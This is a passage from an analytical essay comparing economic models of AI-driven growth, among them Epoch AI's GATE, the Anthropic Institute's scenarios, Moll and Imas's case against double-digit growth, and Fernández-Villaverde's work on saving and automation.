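Either the world is investing much too little in AI or GATE is wrong, and Potlogea and Ho think both may be partly true. They say investors might spend less than would be best for society because a company captures only part of the benefit of its research, governments may restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, and people tend to assume that the future will resemble the past. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see. They can't identify the main cause, but conclude that the simulations are at least some evidence that the world is investing too little.

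The chip figures weaken that conclusion. By GATE's accounting, the world already has more computing power than the planner would have bought, so a shortage of chips can't explain why growth is still 3.5%. If a tenth of the chips that existed in January 2026 spent the year on training, with algorithms twice as good as at the start of 2025, the default settings would put AI's share of tasks at about a fifth to a quarter. Running digital workers on the remaining chips would already have raised world output by roughly a tenth, but nothing close to that has happened.

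Duplicated training could account for much of the gap. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, two economists who host the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell argued that rival laboratories repeat one another's training, and said he would divide all of GATE's training figures by five to represent five leading laboratories. In the example above, this would lower AI's share of tasks to about 13% and the possible gain in output to at most 6%. At the historical trend, making up a fivefold loss would take only about 17 months, so duplication would delay GATE's boom but not prevent it.

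It isn't clear that the market invests too little. Fradkin guessed that it does, because inventors of widely useful technologies capture little of their value. In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub pointed out that companies may overinvest in the short run if they expect the winner to become a monopolist. He also doubted that there is less research than would be good for society, since companies ignore many of the risks they create.

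Golub considered the social planner a reasonable place to start, because sufficiently complete markets would reach the same solution, except for the side effects of research. But he wanted Epoch to add "wedges", meaning taxes, subsidies and other forces that push investment away from the planner's choice. A government might, for example, subsidise investment that makes workers more productive more heavily than investment in AI. Golub thought wedges could greatly change when automation happens, and that studying them was the easiest next step for other researchers. Epoch's research wedge represents only one of these forces.

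On balance, the gap is better evidence of a faulty model than of underinvestment. The model starts with too few chips, sets the cost of rapid expansion at hundreds of times their price, puts one planner in control of all of them, and assumes AI can replace people as soon as it is able to do their work. Companies may still be investing too little, but the $25 trillion figure is weak evidence of the size of the shortfall.

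### What the early miss says about later years

A forecast can be right about growth after full automation even if it gets the date wrong. If AI needs far more training than Epoch assumes, or if companies take ten years to reorganise around it, full automation will come later than in the default run. But the economy could still settle into AK growth (steady exponential growth) once people are no longer essential to any task. A delay might make that growth faster, because chips and algorithms would have had more time to improve.

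Other possible causes of the miss would affect the later years too. If digital workers cost much more than GATE assumes, or if real households and companies never invest nearly as large a share of output as the planner does, growth after full automation will be slower than GATE projects. Correcting the steep adjustment costs would instead make it faster.

The record so far doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Fradkin offered one reason it may stay hard to interpret for some time. Companies often respond to a new technology by first spending heavily on reorganising their work, and the benefits appear in output only years later. Weak growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with either a later boom or no boom.

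Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after studying the model. Benzell argued that even if AI that could do any desk job arrived immediately, only about a quarter of all work might be possible without new machines, and AI would have to take over all of it to produce that much growth. GATE's formulas roughly support this. Raising the share of tasks automated from 10% to 25% could increase output by 20% if people couldn't change jobs and 35% if they could, but only with unlimited digital workers on each of those tasks. His disagreement with Epoch is therefore mostly about how fast this automation could happen.

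Benzell also tried the interactive version's most pessimistic settings and still got growth of 10% in 2030. He objected that a useful model should allow for a future without any takeoff. He also concluded that GDP growth in the simulation became meaningless after full automation. Fradkin thought GATE was mainly valuable as a bridge between economists and technologists, because it forces both groups to state their assumptions. Benzell agreed, and thought the model wasn't yet a practical planning tool.

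### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

A newer model avoids some of these problems because its scope is narrower. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) study how AI might affect the economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September. Korinek and Jones had earlier given Epoch feedback on GATE.

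Users of this model choose how AI will develop instead of having the model calculate it. They set the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them. The model then calculates wages, unemployment and output. It divides workers between cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, which AI can directly affect, and other occupations, such as construction, which it can't. People who lose cognitive jobs must search for new ones, often in the other group, and some remain unemployed for a while.

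Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and in the substantial scenario it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages elsewhere are 34% higher because work that AI can't do becomes scarcer. The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median expectations were close to the substantial scenario.

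The extreme scenario and GATE largely agree about how much a given amount of automation would raise output. If cognitive work were about 60% of all work, half of it would be 30% of all tasks. In GATE, going from 10% to 30% automation could raise output by between 29% and 51%, depending on how easily people change jobs. The 32% in the extreme scenario is near the bottom of that range. Its tasks are somewhat stronger complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 compared with about 0.6 in GATE, so the remaining human work limits output more.

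The models differ much more in how AI reaches that point. GATE calculates the pace of automation from investment, and its planner chooses to spend trillions. The Anthropic Institute's model assumes the pace, and adoption can lag behind what AI can do. Almost all the difference between its scenarios appears after 2027, so growth of 3.5% in 2026 is consistent with even the extreme scenario. In GATE, by contrast, the economy already grows by 23% in 2027.

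Korinek and colleagues also treat capital differently from GATE. They don't model saving decisions or distinguish AI chips from other capital, and they assume that the supply of capital rises by a fixed percentage for each 1% rise in its return. If machines are hard to add quickly, their owners earn more and growth is slower. GATE's planner can expand its capital stock as fast as it is willing to pay for.

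Research plays a small part in both models. Epoch holds general productivity constant in GATE. Korinek and colleagues let AI speed up the discovery of ideas, but physical tasks slow research down and new ideas take time to accumulate. Even in their extreme scenario, the faster discovery of ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. They say their model leaves out some feedback between research and automation, so the true effect is probably larger.

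The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. People therefore still do all the physical work at the end of every scenario. The 15% growth rate is for an economy partway through automation. It is neither a forecast nor an estimate of growth after automation is complete.

### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. In early September, the two economists bet money against outcomes like the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, wagering that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

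Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and they accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth by the same mechanism as in GATE. They suggest thinking about how rich people will be in the future before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, which would already be a dramatic change. Growth of 16.6% a year makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

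That is a good way to notice an implausible number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. Moll and Imas mainly argue that explosive growth requires five assumptions to hold at once, and that some of them probably don't. The assumptions bear on GATE in different ways.

GATE depends heavily on **fast automation throughout the economy**, because the planner uses digital workers as soon as they are worth their cost. Under GATE's formulas, if other sources keep adding 2% a year to growth, total growth averages 4.5% over 15 years when AI takes over about 1.2% of all tasks each year, reaching 28% by the end. Average growth of 10% would require about 3% of tasks each year, reaching 55%. GATE can therefore produce either Moll and Imas's baseline or the growth they consider extremely unlikely, depending on the pace of automation, which nobody can yet predict with confidence.

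Growth will be slower if people spend more of their income on things that AI can't provide, such as care from another person, or on things that depend on scarce physical inputs. GATE includes bottlenecks between tasks, but it assumes that AI will eventually do all tasks and that nobody minds whether a person or an AI does the work. The model can optionally include a fixed factor, such as land, but that factor's importance stays the same however scarce it becomes relative to everything else. Benzell and Fradkin would prefer a version in which the fixed factor becomes a tighter bottleneck as the rest of the economy grows. This would slow growth after full automation as well as before it.

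*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on Imas's newsletter, describes an island where machines have replaced all the workers who caught fish and picked coconuts. The workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, 200 items in all, although the machines could produce 10,000. Output falls because the owners have no reason to run the machines at full capacity.

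GATE rules this out by assuming a single household that receives all the income and always wants more. In a real economy, owners could also invest in more machines, or spend on things other than fish and coconuts. A permanent collapse in demand therefore seems less likely than a temporary one, but the example shows why the distribution of income, which GATE doesn't model, could affect growth.

GATE doesn't model cyberattacks caused by AI, or any other attacks, wars or accidents, so AI in the model can raise output but never destroy it. How much this omission matters depends on how well people defend their systems, which no growth model can determine.

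In GATE, the economy can grow explosively even if AI doesn't automate research and general productivity stays constant, provided that digital workers become cheap and plentiful enough. Chips and algorithms do have to keep improving, but people could do that research. Moll and Imas are therefore too strict in requiring all five of their assumptions, one of which is an explosion of technology caused by automated research. Automating research would still make fast automation more likely.

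Benzell and Fradkin point out a related omission that works in the opposite direction. GATE leaves out the possibility that AI might improve machines that already work without people, for instance by learning when to switch a warehouse's heating on and off. Such gains may be large, since Jones and Tonetti find that better machines, rather than more productive workers, account for most of the past growth in US productivity.

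Moll and Imas's case is strongest against GATE's projections for the early years, which require a lot to change quickly. They deliberately make no claim about 2080 or 2100. If full automation took until then, they could be right about the next 15 years, and GATE's projection of AK growth afterwards could still be correct.

### Saving when machines can replace labour

In October, Marginal Revolution published an excerpt from research by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), his model produces growth of 11.7% a year in one simulation if households choose how much to save. The same technology produces only 2.2% if saving is fixed at 23%, the model's US benchmark for 2025. His working paper *Saving for the Machines* (2026), released two weeks after the excerpt,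 probably contains the full model.

Saving matters much less in an ordinary economy, where investment has diminishing returns. With GATE's exponent for capital, doubling the share of income that people invest eventually makes output about 45% higher than it would otherwise have been, but output then grows no faster than before. Once machines can replace labour, more saving can raise the growth rate, as in the earlier formula for AK growth.

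Suppose 6% of capital wears out each year. For growth to be 2.2% when people save 23% of output, each dollar of capital must produce about 36 cents of output a year. Doubling saving to 46% would permanently raise growth to about 10%. Growth of 11.7% would require investing about half of output. This simple formula leaves out most of Fernández-Villaverde's model, but it shows how the same technology can lead to such different growth rates when saving differs.

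The process can't sustain itself below some level of saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when income from capital and artificial labour provides enough saving to pay for further automation, and calls that point "breakaway". In the example above, saving would have to exceed 17% of output just to replace worn-out machines.

The households in Fernández-Villaverde's model save more mainly because automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital. The return on saving also jumps, with the ten-year real interest rate rising from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation arrives. GATE's planner responds to high returns in much the same way, but it represents everyone at once, so a shift of income between groups can't affect how much it saves.

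Benzell considers this the model's most important limitation. He had told Besiroglu, one of GATE's developers, to let users set the saving rate directly. He thinks the planner's preferences matter mainly because they determine that rate, which they do in a confusing and unrealistic way. Real saving depends on who receives the income, how old they are and whether governments run deficits. Benzell thinks people might even save less if they expect AI to make them rich, because they could afford to spend more now. Fernández-Villaverde's simulations suggest the opposite, and there is no evidence yet from any real economy about which effect would be stronger.

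In his model, households living hand to mouth could lose while output grows. EconoTimes reports that their loss is equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. Temporarily keeping their consumption on its previous trend would cost no more than a fifth of GDP. In the simple example, growth would fall from 11.7% to less than 5% while the support lasted if the whole fifth came out of saving, but it need not fall if the money came out of the owners' own consumption.
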